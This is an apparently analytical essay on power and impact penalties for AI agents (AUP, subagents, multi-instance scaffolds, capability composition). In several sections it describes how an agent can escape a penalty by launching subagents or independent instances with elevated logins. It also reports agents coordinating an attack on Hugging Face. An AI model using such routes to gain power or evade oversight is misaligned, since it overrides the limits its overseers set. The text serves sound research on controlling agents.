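AUP uses a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with the result of doing nothing on that step. The alternative is an *inaction baseline*, which compares the present with a world in which the agent has never acted. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of a related measure called relative reachability, pointed out to Armstrong that the subagent problem depended on the choice of baseline as well as on how one measures power.

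He worked out the consequences in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. With stepwise inaction, an agent that does nothing after building its subagent escapes any penalty, even one that refers to no particular agent. One such agent-neutral measure is his earlier idea, "twenty billion questions", which compares the expected values of a vast number of facts about the world. This measure works with the inaction baseline, because it then compares what has happened with what would have happened without the agent, and the subagent's effects count towards that difference just as the agent's own do.

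A measure tied to one agent does less well. Armstrong found that with the inaction baseline, such a measure still limits losses of ability but mostly fails to limit gains. This is because two agents acting together could attain at least as much as one could while the other follows its program. So if the first agent hasn't lost ability, the pair hasn't either, but limiting the first agent's ability doesn't limit the pair's. The table gives his general conclusions about whether each kind of penalty still works once the agent has a subagent.

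| What the penalty covers | Stepwise inaction | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's gains in ability | Fails | Mostly fails |
| One agent's losses of ability | Fails | Works |
| Changes to the world, whoever causes them | Fails | Works |

Armstrong remarked that the opposite result for gains and losses would have been better for safety. The actual result is also awkward for Turner's revision, which drops the penalty on losses.

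The penalty mostly fails, but it still gives some protection. In the original grid, with the inaction baseline, the subagent may become able to teleport, but it may not press the red button. The penalty now limits particular outcomes instead of power. This is much weaker, because the designer cares about the red button only as a sign of power.

Krakovna thought Armstrong had overstated the problem. Her reply relied on *inaction rollouts*, which compare the next state and the states that would follow if the agent then did nothing for several steps. A rollout would include the subagent's later activity. She argued that it misses the subagent in Armstrong's grid only because the auxiliary goal depends on the first robot alone and the subagent never goes to the red button. In general, an agent could avoid the penalty only for subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary goals, and a designer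 could choose goals that some subagent activity was bound to achieve. One such goal might reward reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed.

Armstrong, in a comment on the same post, objected that this would require a general definition of a subagent, which he suspected was impossible. He also said the penalty for building one would have to exceed the penalty for other useful actions, and that an intelligent subagent could control the auxiliary rewards more finely than almost anything else the agent might do. Krakovna answered that the designer only has to recognize the starting state. She seems to be right about that, but her example would have a drawback in practice. An accepted expense claim also changes the state permanently, so a goal that rewards any departure from the starting state would treat filing a claim much like launching a subagent.

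In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong tried to show that a subagent could get around the rollouts too. A rollout imagines the agent following a fixed policy for some turns and then pursuing an auxiliary goal. The subagent could keep the auxiliary values at the required level in that imagined case and do as it liked otherwise. The agent could take a tiny action, with almost no penalty, to let the subagent know that it is not in the imagined case. Krakovna was not persuaded that this argument covered subagents that actually achieve auxiliary goals, and asked for a worked example. Armstrong's later examples partly support her doubt. If the agent does nothing in both the imagined case and the real one, the subagent cannot tell them apart. The rollout then acts like an inaction baseline and keeps that baseline's limits.

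### Penalties that preserve flexibility

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) looks at penalties that guard against losses and designs an agent whose goal people can replace at any time through an input terminal. To give the agent less reason to manipulate those people, Holtman makes it plan as though its current goal will never change. A side effect appears in a simulation where the agent runs a factory that makes petrol cars and neglects the equipment for electric cars. People then change its goal to making electric cars, and three steps later the equipment breaks beyond repair.

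Holtman solves this with a penalty term built from attainable values, as in AUP. The agent loses 10,000 points if the value it could attain with electric cars as its goal falls below 5. It then interrupts production early on to do the maintenance, and the equipment keeps working. He generalizes the term to a sum over many possible goals, so that the agent stays adaptable to whichever goal people choose next.

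He expects such terms to affect which subagents an agent builds. He argues that when resources are limited and the future is uncertain, the agent will have an incentive to build only subagents it can easily stop or redirect. He doesn't fully explain why, but the likely reason is that a subagent that cannot be recalled ties up resources the agent would need for another goal.

One of Armstrong's own examples supports this. In another version of his grid, the first robot can build a mobile subagent only by giving it its own legs. The robot can then no longer walk to the red button, so to avoid a penalty for lost ability, it must keep the subagent obedient enough to go there when told. AUP also penalizes gains, which discourages obedience because an obedient subagent adds to the power of whoever commands it. Armstrong shows that a subagent can avoid both penalties by staying ready to obey while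 keeping exactly as far from the red button as the first robot would have been if it had never acted.

Holtman presents his view as an expectation and says that the mathematics of safe subagent creation is still largely undeveloped. He notes that creating an unstoppable subagent can be a winning move in some competitive situations. His earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), argues that advanced agents will likely have an incentive to avoid using unstoppable subagents for parts of their work, but it also considers extra safety layers in case something cancels that incentive. Even if the builder can stop its subagent, people may not be able to, because the builder could refuse to pass on their order.

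### From the grid world to a scaffold

Armstrong's robot builds its subagent because that lets it get the reward with the smallest penalty. People usually build scaffolds to get work done, so the part of the argument about motives doesn't apply to most of a scaffold. But the measurement gap is the same, because a penalty that measures what one unit could attain leaves out power held elsewhere in the system, whoever put it there. This is an inference from the formulas, as are the other conclusions here about scaffolds.

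The size of the gap depends on who controls the other instances. A subagent in Claude Code works for the session that started it. If that session can direct the subagent towards any of the auxiliary goals, the session's ideal Q-values already include what the subagent can do, although the network's own estimates of those values could miss it. If the other instance is independent, even perfect Q-values leave a gap. Suppose the expense agent launches a separate session every night to deal with rejected claims, gives it a manager's login and cannot send it further instructions. The first session's own ability to achieve the auxiliary goals barely changes, but the company now has another agent with a manager's powers.

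The argument fits software better than robots in one respect. Armstrong's critics could doubt that a robot could build a subagent without gaining power at some stage, a difficulty he set aside in his general analysis by assuming that building takes a single action. That assumption is close to true for an agent that can start another instance with one command. The agent can also write the new instance's instructions beforehand, as Armstrong's construction requires. It is much less certain that the instance would follow a rule such as "shut down if the first session touches the archive" as precisely as the argument needs.

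The argument also assumes an agent that calculates its penalty and plans around it. Turner later added a note to his 2020 proposal warning against treating reward as a trained system's goal, because reward mainly shapes the system during training. A language model trained with a power penalty might never think about the penalty, but training could still lead it to the same behaviour. If the agent earns the same task reward and a smaller penalty in runs where it hands work to an independent instance, training will favour handing work over.

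That outcome requires the reward to cover more agents than the penalty does. In the grid world, either robot can earn the point, but only the first robot's power counts toward the penalty. The same would be true of the expense agent if it earned a point for every accepted claim, whichever instance filed it, while the penalty measured only its own prospects. If it earned points only for claims it filed itself, handing claims to another instance would gain it nothing, but the company would lose much of the benefit of running several instances.

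A designer could instead widen the penalty to cover every agent that the first one starts. Armstrong's doubt about defining a subagent then becomes a practical problem. In his example, the robot sets a boulder rolling towards the blue button. The boulder does a subagent's job, but it makes no sense to ask what it could attain if it decided to turn south. Scaffolds make part of this easier, because the control software can log every instance it starts. But the log would leave out a plain script that moves money between budgets every night. The expense agent could write such a script in a few lines, and the script would have no goals or choices of its own.

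## Copies and components that are each within their limit

Suppose the control software does log every instance, and the designer gives each one its own power penalty. Handing work to another instance then no longer avoids the penalty. But the penalties can still add up to far less or far more than the power the group has gained. Two small examples with made-up figures show both errors. The conclusions are inferences from the AUP formula.

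### Two keys

A finance system requires two different electronic keys to move money between budgets. One instance of the expense agent works on hotel bills and another on restaurant bills. Each finds a different key and has one chance to save it. The auxiliary goal is again to move money between two budgets by Friday, which earns one point. Without both keys, an instance can only ask the finance manager, who agrees 20% of the time. With both, a transfer succeeds 80% of the time.

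If the first instance saves its key and the second gives no help, the first can still only ask the manager. Its attainable utility is 0.20 with or without the key, so its penalty is 0. The same calculation gives the second instance a penalty of 0. Once both have saved their keys, the pair can move the money with a probability of 0.80, a gain of 0.60 for which neither instance was penalized.

A designer might instead cap each instance, for example by blocking any action that gains more than 0.10. Both keys would pass that test too. A cap can fail even when the gains add up. Suppose ten instances each save a login that covers a few budgets the other logins don't, and each login raises the chance of reaching a randomly chosen budget by 0.06. Together they gain 0.60, while each stays under the cap.

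### Ten instances and one login

Now suppose that ten instances each have one chance to copy the same administrator login, which allows only one session at a time. Without the login, the chance of moving the money is 0.20 for one instance or for all ten, because they would all be asking the same manager. With it, the chance is 0.70, and the remaining failures come from the bank, which would reject the transfer whoever made it. Each instance gains 0.50 from the login, so the ten penalties total 5, even though the group gains only 0.50 and the goal is worth at most one point.

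How much this matters depends on how the designer uses the penalties. If each instance trains on its own reward minus its own penalty, 0.50 is the right size for the first instance to copy the login and too large only for the other nine, which add nothing. If all ten share one reward and the designer subtracts the total, the penalty is ten times too large. Dividing λ by ten would correct this, but it would penalize an instance working alone far too little.

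In the earlier retry example, an action raised the chance of reaching a hard goal from 0.01 to 0.03 per attempt. If ten instances each made one independent attempt, their penalties would total 0.20, fairly close to the group's gain of 0.167. For the easier goal, the penalties would total 1.0 and the group's gain would be 0.079.

### What each instance assumes about the others

For each instance, the other instances are part of the environment, so its Q-values always depend on some assumption about what the others will do. In both examples, the assumption was that the others give no help.

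Suppose each instance instead assumes that the others will get whatever access they can and use it on request. Saving a key then completes the pair, so each instance estimates 0.80 with its key and 0.20 without it. Each incurs a penalty of 0.60, for a total of 1.20, twice the group's gain. The error also reverses for the shared login. An instance that does nothing could ask one of the other nine to make the transfer, so its estimate is 0.70 either way, and all ten penalties are zero.

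The instances act one after another, and both totals are correct if each instance instead assumes that the others will help with the access they already have but won't get any more.

| What each instance assumes about the others | Total penalty, two keys | Total penalty, shared login |
|---|---|---|
| They give no help | 0 | 5 |
| They will get all the access they can, and help | 1.20 | 0 |
| They will help with the access they have now | 0.60 | 0.50 |
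| *The group's actual gain* | *0.60* | *0.50* |

The last assumption works because each penalty starts where the previous one ended. Write v for the group's chance of moving the money, with the instances that have obtained their access in brackets. Then, as long as no step lowers that chance:

[v(1) − v(none)] + [v(1, 2) − v(1)] = v(1, 2) − v(none)

One drawback is that each instance now has to estimate what the whole group could do, including which instance holds which key. Another is that the first instance to save a key gets no penalty and the second gets the full 0.60, even though the transfer needs both keys. If the second instance needed its key for ordinary work, the penalty would discourage the wrong instance.

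An assumption halfway between the two extremes doesn't help. If each instance assumes that every other instance has a 50% chance of getting its access and helping, the penalty for each of the two keys is 0.30, and the total is right. But with the shared login, each instance would be almost certain that at least one of the other nine will have it, so the ten penalties would add up to only about 0.01.

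A network's default assumption about help from other instances probably depends on its training. A network trained without other instances has had no reason to expect help, so its estimates would tend to miss the two keys. A network trained in cooperative teams might expect help from every instance it meets, which would make it cautious about nearly any login, because almost any login completes some dangerous combination if other instances hold the rest.

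Instances that are kept apart can still help each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved individually, which would make the case more like the two keys than the shared login.

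### A theorem about combined capabilities

The two keys illustrate a general result that Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, which is that two sets of capabilities, each safe by itself, can be unsafe together. A capability can be anything a system can do, such as searching for flights or querying a database. A list of rules specifies which capabilities, held together, enable others. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything a system can reach from it, found by repeatedly adding whatever the rules allow until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

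The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together enable f.

- The closure of {u₁} is {u₁}, which is safe.
- The closure of {u₂} is {u₂}, which is safe.
- The closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

In the finance example, u₁ and u₂ are the keys and f is the transfer. It matters that the transfer requires both keys. If every rule had a single prerequisite, anything reachable from two sets together would be reachable from at least one of them alone, so combining safe sets would always be safe.

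Spera's longer example is a travel assistant with twelve capabilities. Under its rules, an agent with only the ability to interpret a customer's request can also search for flights and hotels and check visa requirements, but it can reach nothing else. An agent with only the customer's profile gains no further capabilities. An agent with both can reach all twelve, including booking the flight. A designer who had forbidden unattended bookings and tested the two parts separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

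The paper is a preprint by Spera, who works for the company Minerva CQ. A provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so he has a commercial interest in the checks he recommends. He calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and notes that security researchers have for decades studied privileges that become dangerous in combination. The proof is short enough to check by hand, so none of this casts doubt on the theorem.

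Another of the paper's theorems does look wrong, and it matters for adding up penalties. Spera claims that the number of new capabilities a system gains shows diminishing returns, meaning that each addition brings no more when the system already has others. If that were true, a group's gain could never exceed the sum of its separate instances' gains. But in the paper's own three-capability example, a system that starts with nothing gains one capability from u₁ alone, one from u₂ alone, and three from both, so the claim fails. Spera also uses the claim to derive a guarantee about choosing capabilities one by one, and that guarantee now lacks a valid proof.

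Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6% had a joint requirement, meaning at least one step needed two or more capabilities at once. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. An automatic rule identified the joint requirements in ToolBench, and two people who labelled a tenth of the records by hand mostly agreed with each other. Spera plans to repeat the study on two more collections but has no results yet. The 42.6% figure counts ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking. Joint requirements, which the theorem requires, are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how often a dangerous combination is divided between agents.

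Checking components one at a time can sometimes guarantee the safety of the whole, although Spera concludes that it never can, however good the checks are. If a designer forbids every component from holding u₁, no combination of components can reach f. Assuming that all the others will cooperate has a similar effect in the key example, because each key is penalized as if the group already had the other. But the designer would still need to study the whole system to know that u₁ matters, and banning u₁ would also stop components that need it for harmless work.

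The framework also leaves out things that a power penalty needs. It records whether a group can reach a capability but not how likely the group is to succeed, and it treats a capability as permanent once obtained. It therefore cannot represent ten instances competing for one session. It also assumes that members pool everything they have, so it gives an upper limit on what they could do together but does not show whether they would do it.

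### Copies that inherit the same rules

Nayebi, whose adaptation of AUP computes the penalty from an assistant's beliefs, also considers an assistant that starts other agents. Starting an agent is an explicit action in which the assistant specifies the new agent by its source code, weights or prompt. The state of the world includes a list of every active agent, in which identical copies count separately. Each new agent inherits the same five scores word for word, and any agent it starts must inherit them too.

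Armstrong objected that when a robot is copied, the copy's penalty might still refer to the first robot's power. Nayebi's rule avoids this if each agent applies the scores to its own conduct. Every agent then has the same reasons to wait for approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth and avoid large impacts.

The guarantee limits the chance that, at any point in a run, the assistant acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. That chance is at most some multiple of the errors in its learned scores and its planning, so it is zero if both are perfect. But the multiple depends on the designer's safety margins and grows quickly with the length of the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, Nayebi's formula multiplies the error by 65 for a run of 20 rounds and by about 339,000 for a run of 100, before accounting for the safety margins. (For discount factors this high, the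 proof also relies on capping the rewards.) A limit above 100% guarantees nothing, so the result is of little use for agents that work for hundreds of steps unless their errors are tiny.

The proof covers the actions of a single assistant. A group has more chances to fail, so a limit that holds for each member need not hold for the group. If each of 1,000 members independently had a 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation would be about 63%.

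Inheritance by itself limits how each instance behaves, but it doesn't limit the group's total power. Suppose two instances save one key each, and both obtain approval, tell the truth and leave the off-switch alone. If the auxiliary utility in the impact score is the chance that the individual instance could move the money without help, each has an impact of 0. The pair has still gained 0.60, even though both instances followed all the inherited rules.

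Nayebi's framework allows a better measure because its state lists every active agent. A designer could choose an auxiliary utility that covers all of them, such as the chance that they could move the money by working together. An assistant that knew the group already had the first key would then incur a penalty of 0.60 for saving the second. But the proofs don't require this choice, and Nayebi's examples of auxiliary utilities are a working off-switch and a preserved power supply.

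Nayebi also includes a single meter for the loss of human control, which every action can raise by an amount the designer has set. Sharing one meter across the whole group could be useful here, but the designer sets the amount for each action separately, so two actions that look harmless on their own can each leave the meter at zero. The guarantee for the meter is also loose. Over 20 rounds without a violation, it caps the chance that the meter ever passes 0.9 (on a scale from 0 to 1) at about 98%.

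Approval may protect people better than the impact score does. Waiting for a person's consent has the most weight of the five scores, and someone who saw both requests for keys could refuse the second. But if different managers supervise the two instances, or one manager approves hundreds of requests a day, the combination could go unnoticed. The inherited off-switch is valuable in any case, because a powerful group is much less dangerous if all its members stop when told.

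Inheritance is easiest when the new agent is another copy of the same trained network. If the expense agent starts an instance that runs another company's model, someone first has to build the five scores into that model, through training or otherwise. Attackers might also overwrite the scores after the agent starts. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, and the proposed method is to simulate the agent repeatedly. Checking a group for the two-key problem would require simulating all its members together.

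### Power over teammates

Researchers had worked on penalties for several learning agents before language-model agents became common, though in very small systems. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to keep any one member of a team from being able to ruin the work of the rest. They define the power of agent j over agent i as the most damage that j could do to i's expected reward with a single hostile action:

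power of j over i = i's expected reward if all act as usual − i's expected reward after j's worst single action

Each agent then maximizes the sum over time of its task reward minus λ times the power that others hold over it. With more than two agents, it averages that power across its teammates. Li and Dennis apply the penalty in every situation, including those that arise only after something has gone wrong. If it applied only at the start, the agents would stop guarding against a teammate as soon as that teammate had failed.

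In their simplest game, an agent can make a risky move that earns 3 points but lets the other player reduce this to 0, or a safe move that always earns 2. The risky move is worth 3 − 3λ after the penalty, so the agent plays safe once λ exceeds 1/3. The agents accept a known loss to be less exposed to each other.

For a larger test, Li and Dennis used a version of Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook soup in a small kitchen. The agents can share a nearby pot or use private pots farther away. They earn the most reward when one uses the shared pot and the other uses its private pot, which produces nine soups in the time available. But the agent with the private pot can spoil the soup in the shared pot by adding a single wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight soups, and neither can spoil the other's.

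They compared two training methods against training on reward alone. One method has probability λ of replacing a teammate's action with a hostile one. The other subtracts an estimate of the teammate's power from the reward at every step. The table shows averages over five training runs, with λ = 0.25.

| Training method | Task reward | Power over the first agent | Power over the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
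| Reward alone | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Occasional hostile actions | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Power subtracted from reward | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

Subtracting power from the reward reduced power by about 60% and the reward by about 10%. The difference between the methods was much larger in Li and Dennis's second version, where mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion that lost 100,000 points, and λ was 0.0001. There, subtracting power from the reward cut the power over each agent from six figures to less than 140. With occasional hostile actions, the combined power over the two agents stayed about the same as with no penalty. A hostile action came up only once in 10,000 steps, which gave the agents very few examples to learn from.

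These results show that learners can respond to a penalty on power and keep most of their reward. Applying the method to office software would be harder, because calculating the penalty requires a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and try a different action. The measure also considers only one teammate going wrong for one step. Copies of the same network may all make the same mistake, for example after reading the same misleading instruction, so the damage from a single deviation could greatly understate the risk from a group.

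The larger difficulty for limiting AI power is that Li and Dennis measure what the members can do to each other, not what the team can do to the world. One can fall while the other rises. Ten instances that each have a full payroll login depend very little on one another, so their penalty would be small. That independence protects the team against a hostile or broken member, but it also means that if people switch off one instance, the other nine can carry on with the same access.

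## Reasons for attaching the penalty to the model, and replies

The main reason to attach a power penalty to the bare model is that every copy of the model carries whatever the training achieves, while a limit built into one company's scaffold protects only that company. For example, ten instances with payroll logins may work in ten different scaffolds, but if they are copies of one model, the same training process has shaped them all.

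### What a developer can control

*Enmo Safety* (2026), a proposal for protecting models from the outside, says that most teams that deploy a language model choose it from a catalogue, add a system prompt and some connecting code, and cannot retrain it. Any caution in the weights therefore has to come from the developer. But *Enmo Safety* concludes that the deploying teams have to put their safety work into the scaffold, because they control nothing else.

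During training, developers also cannot measure the power a model will have in scaffolds that other firms build later. *45 Thoughts About Agents*, an essay on agent software, notes that model releases come months apart, while Claude Code sometimes has several releases in one day.

The argument from control supports training the weights, but it doesn't settle whose power the penalty should measure. A penalty on reward during training always acts on the weights, because training uses the reward to adjust them, but its size can still be based on the power of the whole system. In the saved login example, the developer could attach a scheduler during training, calculate that saving the login adds 0.50 to the system's prospects, and penalize the network by that amount. The argument from timing is harder to answer, because a developer can attach only scaffolds that already exist or that somebody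 has thought of.

### Is safety a property of models?

A similar disagreement about AI safety in general began in 2024. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is a phishing email that only mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model never receives, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

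Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes judgement. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor see some use in aligning models and exempt from their argument content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual abuse material.

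Neither essay discusses power penalties, so applying their arguments to them is an inference. The phishing argument extends easily. Suppose the expense agent writes to the IT desk to ask for an administrator login. The message gains the agent nothing in a test environment where no one will answer, but it gains access to the whole finance system in a company where the IT desk grants such requests. If the network receives the same input and returns the same message in both places, a penalty based only on that input and output will be wrong in at least one of them.

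However, Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, where a system earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. They leave the full analysis for elsewhere, but one likely reason is that a person misusing a model can hide the purpose from it, whereas an agent that deliberately seeks power needs some information about what it is seeking. If the expense agent wants the login so that it can approve its own claims, it must have worked out that the login allows this, and training can discourage that kind of plan. But the agent that saved a login for a scheduler it knew nothing about had no plan to discourage, so the argument from missing context applies in full to accidental gains like this one.

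O'Keefe's reply is about where to intervene, and developers can base a change to the weights on a measurement of the system. They can also intervene on both the model and the system around it. OpenAI, for example, trained a model to remember its instructions better during long runs and built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it.

Recent tests give each side some support. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for programming agents, ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max in the same scaffold, Codex. Both passed 97.2% of the ability tasks, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points. Since the scaffold was the same, the difference probably comes from training. In the same tests, the choice of scaffold affected safety more for stronger models than for weaker ones, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

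*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models across several scaffolds and benchmarks, with a sample of 60,112. The scaffold's main effect explained 0.5% of the variation in measured safety, while the benchmark explained 15.1%. Scaffold effects that differed between benchmarks explained another 1.5%, so the small main effect partly reflects gains on some tests offsetting losses on others. If power-seeking follows the same pattern, a reluctance to seek power that is trained into the weights would survive most changes of scaffold. But these experiments measured behaviour, and a scaffold can greatly increase what a model is able to do without changing its behaviour on any test.

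### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, offered a way to describe that difference in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023). They defined three sets of capabilities by the affordances each set assumes. The last column of the table applies their definitions to the expense agent before it has an administrator login.

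| Capabilities | Definition | Do they include moving money between budgets? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Behaviours the system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances | Yes, if the system could operate the finance software |
| Contextual | Behaviours it could exhibit right now, with the affordances it has | No |
| Reachable | The contextual ones, plus those it could exhibit with affordances it could eventually obtain from where it is | Yes, if the IT desk would grant the login |

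For example, a trained model in cold storage is capable of acting as a chatbot, although nobody can talk to it until someone loads it. Another example, of reachable capabilities, is that GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web it can find a calculator.

Getting the login adds to the expense agent's contextual capabilities but not to its absolute capabilities, which are defined as if it already had every possible login. A penalty on absolute capabilities would therefore be zero for the actions that power penalties are meant to discourage. It would instead penalize changes to the system itself, such as further training.

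AUP with ideal Q-values comes closest to measuring reachable capabilities, so it gives almost no penalty for connecting a tool that the agent could have connected at any time. A penalty on contextual capabilities would apply to connecting the tool, but not to disabling the agent's off-switch, since that doesn't immediately let the agent do anything new.

Sharkey and colleagues apply these definitions to a "system" that includes more than the weights. Standing prompts and databases that the model can search count as part of the system, while programs that pass outputs from one instance to another count as affordances. The scaffold is therefore partly inside their system and partly outside it. If the expense agent adds a manual for the finance software to a searchable memory, its absolute capabilities may grow even though its weights are unchanged. They treat a bare model as the special case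 of a system with no such additions.

Sharkey and colleagues' framework also gives two good reasons to consider the model. While a model learns from a fixed collection of text, it can do little except predict that text, so its contextual and reachable capabilities stay roughly constant. Its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal, and a penalty on its reachable capabilities during training would miss this growth. Restricting affordances may also fail against a very capable model. They imagine a model whose only contact with the world is a terminal for talking to researchers. It persuades the researchers to give it internet access.

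Absolute capabilities are harder to measure. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a behavioural test can show that a system is capable of something, but cannot show conclusively that it isn't. Another prompt or tool might have brought the behaviour out. A designer who wants a numerical measure therefore has to settle for testing a limited set of scaffolds.

### The worst scaffold or the average one

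A model-level penalty can take scaffolds into account by asking what the model could achieve in each of a stated set. Let P(a, h) be the power the model would have in scaffold h after taking action a, and P(∅, h) its power there after doing nothing. There seems to be no published penalty of this kind, but AUP suggests two:

worst-case penalty = |max over h of P(a, h) − max over h of P(∅, h)|

average penalty = |Σₕ wₕ × [P(a, h) − P(∅, h)]|

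The weights wₕ add up to 1 and determine how much each scaffold counts. "Worst" means the scaffold in which the model has the most power.

In the saved login example, the measure of power is the agent's chance of moving the money. Saving the login raises that chance from 0.30 to 0.80 with the scheduler, but leaves it at 0.30 in a plain loop that starts no later instances. In a third scaffold, the agent has full access to the finance system from the start, so its chance is 0.98 whether or not it saves the login. The table shows the penalties for saving the login as the set of scaffolds grows, with equal weights and before scaling. The last column shows a further variant, which uses the largest gap in any single scaffold.

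| Scaffolds in the set | Worst-case penalty | Average penalty | Largest single gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain loop, scheduler | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Plain loop, scheduler, full access | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

If the set contains only the plain loop, every version misses the danger. Adding the scheduler fixes this, but adding full access removes the worst-case penalty again, because in its most powerful scaffold the model can already move the money 98% of the time, whether or not it saves a login.

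A general-purpose model would run into this problem with any reasonably broad set of scaffolds. For office goals, a command line, an internet connection and a few administrator accounts might be enough to bring its worst-case power close to the maximum before it has done anything. No action could then raise that power much, so the penalty would stop distinguishing between actions. If the set contained every possible scaffold, worst-case power would measure the model's absolute capabilities, which gaining a login cannot change.

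Averaging shrinks the penalty for an action that matters in few scaffolds. If the scheduler is one of a hundred scaffolds in the set and the login matters in no other, the penalty falls to 0.005. Multiplying λ by a hundred would restore it, but would also multiply the penalty for actions that matter in every scaffold. The average also depends on which scaffolds the designer counts as separate, since listing ten near-copies of the scheduler raises its share. Weighting scaffolds by how often people use them would be less arbitrary, but would give little weight to a rare scaffold with unusual access. Gains in one scaffold can also cancel losses in another unless the designer takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging.

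Taking the largest single gap avoids both problems in the example, but it penalizes too much if the set of scaffolds is unlimited. For almost any file the agent might write, somebody could build a scaffold that treats the file as permission to move money. Saving a note about the hotel cap would then incur as large a penalty as saving the login.

Worst-case power may be more useful for comparing versions of a model before release than for penalizing single actions. Testers would look for the prompts and tools that give each version the most power. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model can give an approximate upper bound on what prompting alone could achieve, which would save testers from trying every prompt. But using the difference in worst-case power between versions as a penalty would discourage any gain in capability, including at the model's intended work.

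Tests in a narrow set of scaffolds can understate a model's abilities in practice as well as in made-up examples. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications. The model completed 26.8% of the scenarios in a minimal scaffold, 10.7% in Claude Code, and 48.2% in a scaffold built specially for this kind of task. A developer who had tested only the two general scaffolds would have badly underestimated the model. Another model, Kimi K3, improved the special scaffold over three rounds by studying failures, so no person had to design it in detail.

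The most powerful scaffold for today's model may be one that next year's model writes, so any list of scaffolds fixed at release may omit it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies this kind of transfer, in which a strong model builds a scaffold around a weaker one whose weights stay fixed. A developer could instead use current models to search for powerful scaffolds, but would still be limited to what those models can find.

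It may be more practical to train the network in many scaffolds and calculate each penalty for the one in use. Saving the login would then incur the full 0.50 whenever a scheduler was attached, undiluted by the other scaffolds. The network would still have to apply what it learned to new scaffolds. Ye and colleagues cite a programming study in which training on feedback from several scaffolds did not improve transfer to a minimal scaffold left out of training. That study concerned skill, and avoiding power might transfer better or worse.

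### Training a scaffold into the weights

Even the division between model and scaffold can change. Ye and colleagues trained the habits a scaffold had produced into the network, a process called *distillation*, and then removed the scaffold.

Ye and colleagues began with specialized scaffolds for three kinds of work, each with its own tools, automatic checks, written skills and stored notes. They rewrote this material as private guidance for a supervisor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.5-9B then worked through training tasks in a minimal scaffold whose only tool was a command line. The supervisor reviewed each response before it took effect, approving sound ones and replacing the others, using only actions available to the smaller model. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 1,269 of these corrected runs and tested it without the supervisor, the guidance or the specialized scaffolds.

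| Test | Original model, minimal scaffold | Original model, specialized scaffold | Distilled model, minimal scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Everyday applications | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

The distilled results come from three separate models, one for each kind of work. This is a fair comparison because the scaffolds were specialized too, but a single model trained on all three kinds of work averaged only 35.8%. Each figure comes from one pass through 100 test tasks or, for the everyday applications, 56 scenarios, so the difference between 41.7% and 44.3% could easily be chance.

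In the chemistry test, the model had to work out which starting materials could produce a given molecule. The scaffold had supplied knowledge about reactions and a program for checking answers, and the distilled model recovered only part of the benefit. The test also suggests that the gains came from the scaffold's guidance and not just from a stronger supervisor. Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections gave a score of 30% with the guidance and 11% without it, while training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own solutions left the score at 12%.

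Ye and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned the scaffold's methods. They identified 28 behaviours, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it. For each behaviour, they selected tasks on which the original model showed it only with the specialized scaffold. The distilled model showed the behaviours without that scaffold in 82.3% of cases, averaged over all 28, but in only about 59% for the four from the everyday applications.

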